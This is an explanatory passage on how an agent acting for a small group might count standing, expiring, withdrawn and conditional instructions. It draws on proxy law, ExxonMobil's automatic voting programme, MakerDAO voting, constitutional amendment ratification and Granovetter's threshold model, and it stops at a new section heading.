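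The last policy is to *ask the author*. The agent writes to Ana: "You asked for A five years ago. Is that still what you want?" If she now wants B, three members want B, and the agent can stop asking. If she still wants A, it asks Ben, and then Chloe if it has to. For five-year-old instructions, this takes 1.9 questions on average.

Without asking, the agent's best guess is B, which is wrong 18% of the time. Asking until the majority is certain costs less than guessing if a wrong action costs more than about ten times as much as one question. If each question takes £5 of somebody's time, the agent should ask before an action that could waste more than about £52.

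Asking is most useful when the agent can't tell which side has the majority, so the oldest instructions aren't the ones most worth checking. When the three As are a month old, they are probably all still right, and asking is worthwhile only if a wrong action is at least about 61 times as bad as a question. At 16 months, the group's real majority is about equally likely to favor A or B, and five times is enough. At five years, the agent can be fairly confident of B without asking, so the threshold goes back up to ten. Asking is not useful when three members have recently asked for the same action.

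| Policy | Three five-year-old As against two fresh Bs | Who gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | A, by 3 to 2 | Settled members, and opinions that their authors have given up | The action may have lost its majority long ago |
| Discount by age | B, by 2 to 0.41 | Members who keep re-sending | Speaking order matters again |
| Drop after a year | B, by 2 to 0 | Members who write at least once a year | Sudden changes when nobody has changed their mind |
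| Ask the author | Whatever the authors now want | Members who reply | Interruptions |

All of these except counting in full require the agent to notice how old an instruction is, an ability that researchers test separately. Asking also leaves undecided what the agent should do if Ana doesn't answer. Treating her silence as a yes means counting her instruction in full, while treating it as a no means dropping it. American companies have faced this choice with shareholders who don't vote.

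### Proxies that lapse

A *proxy* authorises someone else to vote a shareholder's shares, usually at a company's annual meeting. Proxies follow the per-person rule. Under the Minnesota Statutes on nonprofit corporations, for example, members can revoke their own proxies by voting in person, giving written notice or delivering a later appointment form, without affecting anyone else's. But an instruction can outlive its author's wishes, because the same law lets the corporation keep accepting a member's proxy after the member dies, until someone notifies it of the death.

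Legislatures have mostly made proxies expire after a set period, which shareholders can change. Under section 212(b) of the Delaware Code, nobody may vote a proxy more than three years after its date "unless the proxy provides for a longer period". Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for company law. The American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) counted 33 jurisdictions that had adopted all or substantially all of it. Vermont's version of the Act's proxy section, *§ 7.22. Proxies* in the Vermont Statutes, makes an appointment valid for 11 months unless the form expressly provides for longer.

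California also has an 11-month default. The National Law Review (2024) explains that companies usually collect proxies for an annual meeting. A proxy that lasts 11 months expires before the next annual meeting. If members switch views 0.2 times a year, an instruction has an 85% chance of still matching its author's view at the 11-month limit and a 65% chance at the three-year limit.

A shareholder can waive the three-year limit with a phrase in the proxy. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) describes a bankruptcy court's ruling that a Delaware proxy can last longer than three years without naming an end date. It can run until an event, such as the payment of a court judgment, or until the latest date the law permits. California and Minnesota are stricter with nonprofit corporations, capping their members' proxies at three years regardless of what the proxy says.

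Federal rules are stricter for companies listed on the stock market. Rule 14a-4(d) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, says that a proxy can't give someone authority to vote at any annual meeting after the next one, or at more than one meeting. This is a round rule, since every meeting starts with empty slots. When the SEC adopted the first of these limits in the 1940s, it said it wanted to stop companies from collecting proxies before shareholders had the information they needed.

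### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

On 15 September 2025, the oil company ExxonMobil asked the SEC's staff to allow it to let individual investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends, at every meeting, until they opt out. Its letter, which the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) reproduces, said that these investors held nearly 40% of the company's shares but had voted only a quarter of them at the latest annual meeting.

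The instruction covers either all matters or all except contested board elections and certain mergers and sales. ExxonMobil casts the votes on the day it files the official papers for a meeting. Investors still receive those papers, and voting directly overrides the automatic vote for that meeting. Once a year, outside the voting season, the company reminds investors that they are enrolled and can leave.

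The reminder was central to ExxonMobil's legal argument. A proxy can't cover more than one meeting, but the company argued that investors who receive a reminder and do nothing have made a choice, which it called "a reaffirmation or renewal" of the instruction. On this view, investors who stay silent give the instruction again every year, so it never goes out of date. The SEC's staff replied the same day that they would not recommend enforcement action under the two rules in question. They relied on the company's description of the programme, including the reminders and the overrides, and expressed no legal conclusion.

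*New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025), by Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the programme, presents it as a way to hear from people without the time or resources to study every proposal. Over the previous five years, about 90% of the individual investors who voted had supported every one of the board's recommendations, which gave ExxonMobil some evidence of what the others wanted. But the investors who vote are a self-selected minority, so the figure doesn't show how the others would have voted.

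A month later, the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, a pension fund, sued the directors in federal court in New Jersey. It argued that the rule makes management responsible for obtaining fresh and informed consent, whereas the programme leaves shareholders to remember to cancel. It called the result a "blank check" that would entrench the board and dilute the votes of everyone who had read the papers. *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, objected more mildly that choosing by doing nothing lacks the intention of an ordinary vote, and that investors who have given a standing instruction may stop following the company's affairs altogether.

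ExxonMobil's own argument for the programme makes it hard to accept treating silence as consent. If individual investors are too busy to open the voting papers, as the company says, many will be too busy to open the reminder. Suppose the company reminds 100 enrolled investors and 25 reply. Whether the other 75 instructions stay in force then depends entirely on how the company interprets silence. The right to override is a stronger safeguard because it lasts until the meeting, but it too protects only people who are paying attention.

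Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, whose office helps run the city's pension funds, complained in a letter to shareholders that ExxonMobil's automatic voting programme renews itself indefinitely and is open only to people who will back the board (*Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, 4 May 2026). His office had proposed adding other options, which could include a general policy of voting against management, according to PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*. ExxonMobil's board answered that offering options against its own recommendations would conflict with its duties. Levine replied that the ordinary voting form already lets shareholders vote either way.

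The complaint about one-sidedness applies to any group that lets instructions persist. If members who want A can leave a standing instruction but members who want B have to write in every time, all the forgotten instructions will be for A. Counting a silent member's instruction in full is fair between settled and active members only if both sides can leave instructions in place.

Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 shareholders, who together held over 3% of ExxonMobil's shares, had enrolled by 1 March 2026. ExxonMobil said in its annual meeting papers that it had cast their votes on 8 April, seven weeks before the meeting on 27 May. The most contentious item was a plan to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Because the plan involved a merger, the company cast no automatic votes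 on it for investors who had chosen the narrower instruction.

The move to Texas passed with 71.2% of the vote, and Levine's proposal failed with 23.5%, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026). The programme was too small to have decided either result. But it could grow, because the shares that individual investors held but didn't vote in 2025 came to about 30% of the company.

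The courts haven't settled whether a reminder followed by silence counts as a new instruction. Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* reports that the New Jersey judge transferred the pension fund's case because it had too little connection with the state. Texas law allows a long-lived proxy. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Section 21.368. Term of Proxy* (2023) sets the familiar 11-month limit, "unless otherwise provided by the proxy".

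### Votes that stay until their owner moves them

MakerDAO, now called Sky, deliberately counts old votes in full. It is a lending system that runs on a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders of its governance tokens vote on changes to the system, and more tokens give more votes. To vote, they lock their tokens in a contract and assign them to a proposal, where the tokens stay until their owner moves them.

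Anyone can put up a rival proposal at any time. MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* (2021) explains that voting on a proposal continues until it has more support than the last successful one. Holders who are content with the status quo can leave their tokens where they are.

Old votes make a takeover harder. If they lapsed after a year of silence, somebody with a modest number of tokens could wait for the governing proposal's support to fall and then take over a system that holds other people's money. Old votes also make routine changes harder. *Continuous Voting and the peculiarities of the 7/26 Executive Stability Fee Vote*, a commentary on an attempt to change the fee that borrowers pay, found no real risk to the platform but noted that the change would take more tokens than people might have guessed.

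The barrier can be high. In May 2025, MakerDAO's voting website, *Maker Governance*, listed 134,058 of the contract's 185,455 tokens behind the governing proposal. If each holder backs one proposal at a time and no new tokens arrive, a rival proposal with all the remaining tokens would still fall short by more than 82,000. To win, it would also need the owners of at least 41,331 tokens to move them from the governing proposal, since each token moved narrows the gap by two.

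Later that month, holders voted on a proposal to begin replacing the old token, MKR, with a new one, SKY (Sky, 2025). By late April 2026, Sky showed 6.90 billion of the 7.01 billion new tokens in the contract, more than 98%, behind the governing proposal, which had passed only days before. Almost all the votes in the contract were therefore recent, although nothing had forced their owners to move them. A few large holders who vote every time could produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that most people were paying attention.

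The system was still in use in November 2026, when MakerDAO's website listed a proposal that passed on the 6th and took effect on the 9th. Because new proposals keep arriving, a forgotten vote does less harm here than in the group of five. If Ana leaves her tokens on a proposal that has since lost, they help neither the current proposal nor its next rival. In the group of five, the instruction for A that she gave five years ago still counts in full only because the group is still choosing between A and B.

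## What happens when an instruction expires or is withdrawn

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have asked for A, and Dev and Eve have asked for B. Ana and Ben both wrote "A until Friday". At midnight on Friday their instructions expire, and the profile changes from A, A, A, B, B to blank, blank, A, B, B. B now leads by 2 to 1, so the agent switches from A to B, even though nobody has sent a message or changed their mind.

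Order invariance still holds. Ana and Ben wrote their end dates into their instructions, so Saturday's profile is the same whichever of the five spoke first. But the agent now has to track dates as well as new messages, and a member who stopped paying attention after the vote may find that the result has reversed.

### When a majority runs out

The agent could act on the remaining instructions and switch to B. That respects what Ana and Ben wrote, since they asked for A only until Friday. But two of the five members would then be deciding for the group, and their decision might not last. If Ana forgot to extend her instruction and renews it on Monday, the vote is 2–2, the tie goes to A, and the agent has changed course twice because she missed a date.

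A warning would help. On Wednesday the agent could write, "Two instructions for A end on Friday. Without them I will switch to B." ExxonMobil sends its shareholders a similar reminder each year, but a shareholder who ignores it stays enrolled, whereas a member who ignores this warning is no longer counted. The agent should write to all five members, because writing only to Ana and Ben would amount to canvassing for A.

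The agent also has to consider the end dates together. If Ana's instruction ends on Thursday and Ben's on Friday, Ana's lapse leaves a 2–2 tie, which A wins. An agent that warns people only when the action is about to change would warn Ben but let Ana's instruction expire without telling her.

The agent could also keep its current action until three of the five members ask for a different one. B already has two of the three instructions still in force, but the agent continues with A, which only Chloe still requests, until a third member asks for B. This suits work that is disruptive to stop partway, such as a house move. However, like a switching margin, it makes the action depend on more than the current profile. If Ana and Ben had never spoken, the agent would have chosen B from the same three instructions.

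How strongly the agent should favor holding depends on why the instructions ended. If Ana set the Friday expiry herself, an agent that carries on with A after Friday is ignoring part of her instruction. If the group's general time limit ended it, she never asked for A to stop, and continuing for a few more days doesn't wrong her. For most groups, the best policy is probably to warn everyone and then act on the remaining instructions, holding only when the switch would be hard to undo.

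If all five instructions lapse, the vote is 0–0. A tie-break in favour of A would then have the agent do A even though no member has a current instruction asking for it, so the group may want the agent to stop instead.

### Whether the earlier instruction comes back

Suppose Ana has a standing instruction for A. On Monday she writes, "B for this week." When the week ends, her slot could go back to A or become blank.

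Whether Ana's earlier instruction returns or her slot stays blank can decide the vote. Suppose Ben wants A, Chloe and Dev want B, and Eve has no instruction in force. If Ana's earlier instruction for A returns, the vote is 2–2 and A wins on the tie-break. If her slot is blank, B wins 2–1.

Most people would expect the A to return, because Ana made an exception for one week and gave no sign of dropping her usual preference. But suppose she had written "Make it B" on Monday, with no end date, and "Forget what I said on Monday" on Thursday. She would have replaced her A and then withdrawn the replacement without naming another choice, so she may want A back or may no longer want either option.

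Under the basic per-person rule, the agent can't distinguish these cases, because each new message erases whatever the slot held. The agent needs a *layered slot*, with a standing layer and, on top of it, a temporary layer that holds an instruction and its end date. The temporary instruction counts until it ends. Then the standing layer counts again, or the slot is blank if that layer is empty.

| What happens | Standing layer | Temporary layer | Ana's slot counts as |
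|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes "A" | A | Empty | A |
| She writes "B for this week" | A | B until Sunday | B |
| Sunday passes | A | Empty | A |
| She writes "Make it B" | B | Empty | B |
| She writes "Forget that" | Empty | Empty | Blank |

If Ana writes "A from now on" midweek, the agent should save A in the standing layer and clear the temporary one. Otherwise her newest message would have no effect until Monday. If she writes "Forget about this week", the agent should clear only the temporary layer.

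The layers fit the deletion condition, under which deleting a replaced message from the history must not change the agent's action. "B for this week" sets aside Ana's A for the week without replacing it, so the condition doesn't apply to the A. If she says "Make it B", however, the B replaces the A. Automatically restoring the A when she withdraws that B would break the condition, because if the A were deleted from the history, the same withdrawal would leave her slot blank.

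A standing instruction can also expire while a temporary one is in effect. Suppose the group's standing instructions last a year, and on Monday Ana sends a temporary instruction, B, that lasts until Sunday. If her standing instruction, A, expires on Wednesday, she will have no instruction in place when B ends. The group could instead treat B as a sign that she still stands by A, and restart A's year on Monday.

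### How the law treats repeals and old wills

Legislatures face the same problem when they repeal a law that had repealed an earlier one. Under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of repealing act* (2024), the earlier law stays repealed unless Congress expressly revives it. This default prevents Congress from accidentally reviving a law that its members may not have had in mind when they voted.

English law is similarly strict about wills. Under section 22 of the *Wills Act 1837*, a person can revive a revoked will only by executing it again or by making a *codicil* (a formal supplement) that shows an intention to revive it. If a newer will revoked an older one, tearing up the newer will does not revive the older one.

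Many American states give more weight to what the person seems to have wanted. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Revival of revoked will* follows the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for states to adopt. If a woman destroys a second will that revoked all of her first, the first stays revoked unless the circumstances or her statements show that she wanted it back. If the second will revoked only part of the first, destroying the second restores that part unless the evidence shows that she didn't want it back. According to CEB's *Probate Code*, California presumes in both cases that the old provisions stay revoked.

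| Law | After withdrawing a complete replacement | After withdrawing a partial change |
|---|---|---|
| England | Old will stays revoked without a formal revival | Old part stays revoked without a formal revival |
| Hawaii | Old will stays revoked unless evidence shows she wanted it back | Old part returns unless evidence shows she didn't want it |
| California | Old will stays revoked unless evidence shows she wanted it back | Old part stays revoked unless evidence shows she wanted it back |

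Hawaii's distinction makes sense for an agent too. Someone who changes one clause and then withdraws the change probably wants the old clause back, because they still relied on the rest of the document, but someone who replaces the whole document has made a new plan. By that reasoning, if Chloe asks for "A today", changes the day to Friday and then withdraws the change, the agent should go back to "A today". If Ana replaces A with B and then withdraws B, the agent should leave her slot blank.

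The English rule leaves less room for interpretation than the American one, which requires someone to weigh the evidence. Under the comment on the uniform rule in *Section 2-509 Revival of Revoked Will* (2015), courts should consider all the evidence, including what the person said afterwards. Courts usually face the question after the person who made the will has died. An agent can ask Ana, "Should I go back to A?", and needs a presumption only until she answers.

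Expiry should normally affect only what the agent does next. When a temporary federal law expires, *1 U.S.C. § 109* (2016) preserves the liabilities people incurred under it, unless that law provides otherwise. Similarly, if the agent ordered goods on Thursday under an instruction that ended on Friday, the group still has to pay for them.

### What blanks do to the count

As instructions lapse, the agent may end up acting for a small part of the group. Suppose Farah and Gus join, making seven members. Chloe asks for A, Dev and Eve ask for B, and the other four slots are blank. B has two of the three instructions still in force, but the support of only two of the seven members.

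The group could require a quorum, such as four live instructions. Or it could use a *fixed denominator*, counting support as a share of the whole membership, so that an action needs four of the seven members no matter how many slots are blank.

| Live instructions | Majority of live instructions | Same, with a quorum of four | Four of seven members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, A | B | No result | No result |
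| B, B, B, A | B | B | No result |
| B, B, B | B | No result | No result |
| B, B, B, B | B | B | B |

As with voting in rounds, an instruction against an option can help that option by counting toward the quorum. Suppose the quorum is four and B leads A by 3 to 1. If the one instruction for A lapses, only three instructions remain and B loses its quorum.

With a fixed denominator, lapsed instructions for A don't affect whether B has enough support. In the group of five, if an action needs three instructions, A still loses its majority when Ana's and Ben's instructions lapse, but Dev's and Eve's instructions for B are no longer enough to decide the matter.

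The drawback is that the group will often reach no decision. If three of the seven never write, the other four must all agree. The group also has to keep its membership list up to date, because someone who has left but remains on the list makes every action harder to approve.

If the group wants the action to depend only on the current profile, it has to name a default, such as stopping, in advance for "no result", as it does for ties.

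### An amendment that took 202 years

Under Article V of the United States Constitution, Congress usually proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the amendment takes effect once three quarters of all states have ratified it. Because the threshold is a share of all states, a state that does nothing holds the amendment back as much as one that rejects it. No state can cancel another's ratification. Article V sets no time limit on a ratification and has no provision for withdrawing one.

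In 1789 Congress proposed an amendment to delay any change in its members' pay until after the next election, but too few states ratified it. Ohio ratified it in 1873 to protest against a congressional pay rise, and no other state followed for a century. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 4* describes how Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in a 1982 class paper that states could still ratify the amendment because Congress had never set a deadline. Watson's instructor gave the paper a C and reportedly called the amendment a "dead letter".

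Watson then campaigned for the amendment, and more than thirty legislatures ratified it from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. According to Annenberg Classroom, Michigan and New Jersey took the total past the required 38 on 7 May 1992. Ten ratifications would have been enough when there were thirteen states. The requirement rose as states joined the country, but the earliest ratifications still counted.

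The U.S. Supreme Court had once used this amendment as an example of one that was surely too old. In *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), a man arrested for transporting alcohol challenged the Eighteenth Amendment, which introduced Prohibition, because Congress had set a seven-year limit for ratifying it. The Court upheld the limit, reasoning that ratifications should be close enough in time to show what people across the country wanted at about the same moment. Otherwise, it warned, votes from generations "now largely forgotten" could combine with those of the present. Its examples included two amendments proposed in 1789, one of them the pay amendment, which was still pending.

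A group of five can run into the same difficulty. Suppose they agree to adopt a proposal once four of them have asked for it, and their instructions never expire and can't be withdrawn. Ana and Ben ask for it in March but change their minds in May. Chloe and Dev ask for it in June. The proposal now has its four instructions, although no more than two people ever wanted it at the same time.

The Justice Department's *Congressional Pay Amendment* (1992) rejected the Court's reasoning and concluded that the amendment was valid. The Court's remarks about old amendments weren't binding, because the only question before it was whether Congress could set a deadline. The Constitution states its time limits elsewhere, such as the ten days a president has to sign or veto a bill. A state considering ratification also has to know whether an amendment is still open, and it can't work that out from an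 unwritten rule requiring ratification within a "reasonable" time. The department also argued that a consensus built over decades may be especially suitable for a constitution.

That last argument would be stronger if the states had clearly been free to change their minds. Leaving an instruction in place suggests continued support only if the member could have withdrawn it. The pay amendment didn't test whether a state could withdraw its ratification, because no state had sent the federal government a withdrawal. Vermont had come closest. In the early 1800s, after ratifying the amendment, its legislature passed a resolution opposing a nearly identical proposal from Kentucky, but the department did not treat this as a withdrawal.

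Congress and the National Archivist, who certifies amendments, accepted the Twenty-Seventh Amendment's ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 6* (2023), this suggests that an amendment without a deadline stays open until enough states ratify it.

### States that took their ratifications back

Whether a state could withdraw its ratification mattered in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment needed 28 of the 37 states. Ohio and New Jersey had ratified it and later passed resolutions withdrawing their consent. On 20 July, Secretary of State William Seward listed 28 ratifying states, including those two, and called the effect of the withdrawals doubtful. Without Ohio and New Jersey, the amendment would have been two states short, and still one short after Georgia ratified the next day. Congress counted both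 and declared the amendment adopted.

The U.S. Supreme Court described this history in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), a case about a child labour amendment that Congress had proposed in 1924 without a deadline. Kansas rejected the amendment in 1925 and ratified it in 1937, after the lieutenant governor broke a 20–20 tie in the state senate. The losing senators argued that the rejection was final and that thirteen years was too long.

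Their lawyers pointed out that successful ratifications had taken about a year and a half on average, and never more than about three years and seven months. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that a fair time limit would depend on how political, social and economic conditions had changed since the proposal, and that a court was badly placed to judge those changes. His opinion let Congress decide whether an amendment had lapsed, and what effect an earlier rejection or an attempted withdrawal should have.

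The Justice Department later objected that this approach gives states no guidance when they need it. If Congress settles the time limit only at the end, states have to vote without knowing whether their votes will count.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

The dispute over the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) involves both time limits and withdrawals. The amendment would forbid denying anyone equal rights because of their sex. Congress proposed it in 1972 and gave the states until March 1979 to ratify it. By then 35 had done so, three short of the 38 required. The Justice Department (2020) notes that Congress extended the deadline to 30 June 1982 by a simple majority in each house, although proposing an amendment takes two thirds. No more states ratified during the extension.

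Nevada ratified the amendment in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in 2020, bringing the total to 38. But five states had voted in the 1970s to rescind their ratifications: Nebraska, Tennessee, Idaho, Kentucky and South Dakota. As Bomboy (2026), in *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment*, points out, whether they could do so is still an open question. The result depends on which ratifications count:

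| | Rescissions have no effect | Rescissions count |
|---|---|---|
| Late ratifications count | 38: adopted | 33: five short |
| Late ratifications don't count | 35: three short | 30: eight short |

Supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment have to show both that states cannot rescind their ratifications and that the deadline for ratifying isn't binding. In 2024 the American Bar Association backed the principle that Article V does not let a state rescind. ERA NOW's *Equal Rights Amendment Background on the Congressional Joint Resolution* (2026), a summary by campaigners, argues that the deadline isn't binding, partly because Congress put it in the introduction to its resolution and not in the amendment that the states approved. The Justice Department's *Ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment* (2020) concluded that the amendment had lapsed and that Congress could not revive it, only propose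 it again. The department's *Effect of 2020 OLC Opinion on Possible Congressional Action* (2022) added that the earlier opinion did not prevent Congress or the courts from considering the matter.

Congress has tried to settle it by declaring the amendment valid despite the deadline. The House of Representatives passed a resolution to do this in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate didn't vote on it. In 2023 the Senate voted 51 to 47 in favor of the effort, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. A petition to force a vote in the House gathered 214 of the 218 signatures it needed.

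The Archivist refused to certify the amendment in December 2024. A month later, President Joe Biden said that it had met every requirement, but he did not ask the Archivist to certify it. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Valame v. Trump* (2025) that the states had not ratified the amendment before the 1982 deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 22 June 2026, according to its docket for *Vikram Valame, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump* (2026). This leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

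A separate lawsuit in Massachusetts, by the campaign group Equal Means Equal, challenges the men-only register for military conscription. Marshall (2026), writing for the group in *The Court Admits Discrimination*, reported that the district court dismissed the case in April 2026 because an earlier Supreme Court decision had upheld the register. The group filed its opening brief on appeal on 3 August, according to Marshall (2026) in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*. The ERA was still not an official part of the Constitution that summer.

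The dispute over how to count ratifications is hard to resolve because everyone can now see whom each answer would help, so people arguing about the count are also arguing about the amendment. The group of five would have the same problem if they decided whether lapsed instructions count only after Ana's and Ben's had lapsed. Chloe would have a reason to say yes, and Dev and Eve would have a reason to say no. If the group chooses the rule before anyone gives an instruction, nobody knows whose instruction will expire first.

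A group that sets a deadline also needs to agree in advance on how it works. Congress set one for the ERA, but people still disagree about whether it was binding where Congress put it and whether Congress can lift it after it has passed. The five would need to agree on who can extend a time limit, by what vote, and whether they can do so after it expires. They would also need a cutoff for withdrawals. Ana should be able to take back her A while the group is still deciding, but if the agent has paid a non-refundable deposit, her withdrawal can affect only what the agent does next.

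## Instructions that depend on facts or on other members

Members often want to say more than "A" or "B". Ana might write "B if it rains", or "A if Ben wants it too". The agent can keep such instructions if a slot can hold a *function*, a rule that gives A, B or a blank once the agent fills in whatever the rule refers to. A plain "A" is a rule that always gives A. As before, each member can replace only their own rule.

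Instructions that depend on the weather or the date cause mostly practical problems. Instructions that depend on other members are harder to handle, because two such instructions can contradict each other or be consistent with more than one outcome.

### Conditions on facts and dates

Call the relevant facts at the moment the agent acts *w*, and let *g* with a member's name stand for that member's rule. The action is then:

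*f*(*g*Ana(*w*), *g*Ben(*w*), *g*Chloe(*w*), *g*Dev(*w*), *g*Eve(*w*))

If two histories leave the same rules in the slots, the agent takes the same action on the same facts, so order invariance still holds. A simple example is an instruction with an end date, which depends only on today's date.

The agent has to apply each rule when it acts, not when the message arrives. Suppose Ana writes "B if it's raining, otherwise A" at nine, during a shower, and Dev writes at ten, when it is dry. An agent that evaluated Ana's rule on arrival would record B for her. If she had written at ten and Dev at nine, it would have recorded A for her.

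"B if it rains" also leaves out what Ana wants on a dry day. Her earlier instruction may still apply then, as it did after "B for this week" expired. But the agent can ask her when she gives the new instruction and store the complete rule.

People may disagree about the fact an instruction depends on. It can rain at Ana's house and stay dry at Ben's, or rain can be forecast and never fall. The agent would then settle the disagreement by choosing which weather report to read. Ana can prevent this by naming a source and a time, such as "B if the airport weather station has recorded rain by noon". The group also needs a rule for when the source is unavailable, such as leaving the slot blank.

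Some conditions fail because nobody checks them. If Chloe writes "A unless the supplier raises its price", the agent has to look up the price before every order, and Chloe may assume that it does. An agent that never looks will keep counting her as supporting A even after the price rises. Her slot will still appear up to date because it contains exactly what she wrote.

Conditions on facts can also make a large majority fragile. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each say "A, but B if it rains", while Dev and Eve say "A". A leads 5 to 0 on a dry day, but if it rains, B wins 3 to 2 without anyone sending a new message. A member who can influence the condition also gains power over other people's slots. If three members have asked for B whenever the room is below 18 degrees, Eve can get B by opening a window.

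A condition may refer to another decision the group is making. *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control* (2022) studies *conditional approval voting*, in which voters can make their view on one issue depend on the outcome of another. A resident might support one public project only if the town also carries out another that matters more to her. The agent can't look up that outcome the way it would look up the weather, because the agent's own choice determines the outcome. It has to compare whole combinations of decisions, as it did when the choice of action depended on the choice of day.

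### Conditions on other members

When a rule refers to other members, the agent needs a *consistent solution*, which assigns each member an A or a B so that everyone's rule is satisfied at once. There may be no such solution, or there may be several.

| Ana's rule | Ben's rule | Consistent solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever Ben wants | The opposite of whatever Ana wants | None |
| A if Ben wants A, otherwise B | A if Ana wants A, otherwise B | Both A, or both B |

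In the first case, Ana's rule requires her choice and Ben's to match, while Ben's rule requires them to differ, so an agent that kept updating one slot after the other would never finish. If both started at A, it would change Ben to B, then Ana to B, then Ben to A, then Ana to A, and then repeat the cycle. If Chloe wants A while Dev and Eve want B, A has a majority only when Ana and Ben both count as A. The agent would therefore switch to A and back to B in every cycle, even if nobody sent a new message.

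In the second case, two outcomes are consistent with the rules, and an agent might choose between them by processing the messages in order of arrival. Suppose Ana's slot held A and Ben's held B before they sent their new rules. The other three are as before.

| Order of the new rules | What the agent records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | Ben's slot holds B, so Ana becomes B; Ben then stays at B | B, by 4 to 1 |
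| Ben, then Ana | Ana's slot holds A, so Ben becomes A; Ana then stays at A | A, by 3 to 2 |

The final rules are identical, but the action depends on the order of two people's messages. The deletion condition also fails, because the result depends on the plain A and B instructions that Ana and Ben have replaced.

If the agent refuses any message that would complete a loop, the outcome depends on arrival order, because the agent accepts whichever of Ana's and Ben's rules arrives first and refuses the other. To keep order invariance, the group would have to decide beforehand whose instructions others may refer to, and require those members to give plain ones.

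The agent doesn't always need to resolve a loop. If Chloe, Dev and Eve all want A, A has the three votes it needs, whatever Ana and Ben turn out to want.

### Why "if enough others want it" works better

Suppose a member's instruction may depend only on how many others want A. Each member gives a *threshold*, *k*, meaning "A if at least *k* others want A, otherwise B". A threshold of 0 is a plain A. With five members there are only four others, so a threshold of 5 is a plain B.

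These rules are *monotone*, meaning that more support for A can switch a member from B to A but never from A to B. Ben's wish to do the opposite of Ana is not monotone. Monotone rules always have at least one consistent solution. To find one, the agent starts with no supporters of A, adds anyone whose threshold the current supporters meet, and repeats until it can add no one else. Nobody it has added drops out, because the number of supporters only grows.

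The order in which the agent checks people doesn't change who ends up on the list. Suppose one run adds somebody whom another run never adds, and take the first such person. Everyone the first run added earlier is also on the second run's final list, so that list satisfies this person's threshold and the second run would have added them too. The same argument works with any consistent solution in place of the second run. Every solution therefore includes everyone whom building up adds, so building up reaches the smallest solution.

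The agent can also start by counting everyone as a supporter, then remove anyone whose threshold the other supporters don't meet. By the same reasoning, this reaches the largest solution.

| Thresholds (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve) | Building up from nobody | Cutting down from everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev: A wins 4 to 1 | The same four: A wins 4 to 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 5 | Ana alone: B wins 4 to 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev: A wins 4 to 1 |
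| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nobody: B wins 5 to 0 | Everybody: A wins 5 to 0 |

In the first row, Ana's support for A brings in Ben, the two bring in Chloe, and the three bring in Dev. In the second row, Ben wants two supporters instead of one, which allows two solutions. In one, nobody joins Ana, because Ben and Chloe are each waiting for a second supporter. In the other, Ben, Chloe and Dev all support A, and each is satisfied because there are three other supporters. Both solutions respect what all five members wrote, so the agent's choice between them decides the majority.

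*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes the same effect in crowds. In its example, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot stops at one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

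His process builds up from nobody. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is at most *x*, then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Because nobody leaves, the share can only rise, and it always settles. In the second crowd, all 100 people rioting would also be a consistent outcome, but the process never reaches it.

Enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to the result. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast Granovetter's first crowd with a group that is much keener to act together, but whose members all wait for someone else to throw the first rock. The last row of the table shows such a group. Each of the five would support A if just one other person did, but if we start with no supporters of A, nobody's condition is met and all five support B.

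This also makes the agent less stable. With plain instructions, no single member can reverse a 4–1 majority. Here Ben can turn 4–1 for A into 4–1 for B by raising his threshold from 1 to 2, because Chloe's and Dev's support depended on his. He has changed only his own slot, and the others chose to make theirs depend on how many people supported A, but the result may surprise them.

To be order-invariant, the agent has to rebuild the solution from scratch after each message. Suppose it instead starts from its existing list of four supporters when Ben raises his threshold. All four are still satisfied, so it keeps doing A. An agent that received only Ben's new threshold would do B, so the old threshold would still be affecting the action after Ben had replaced it.

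### Building up from nobody is not neutral

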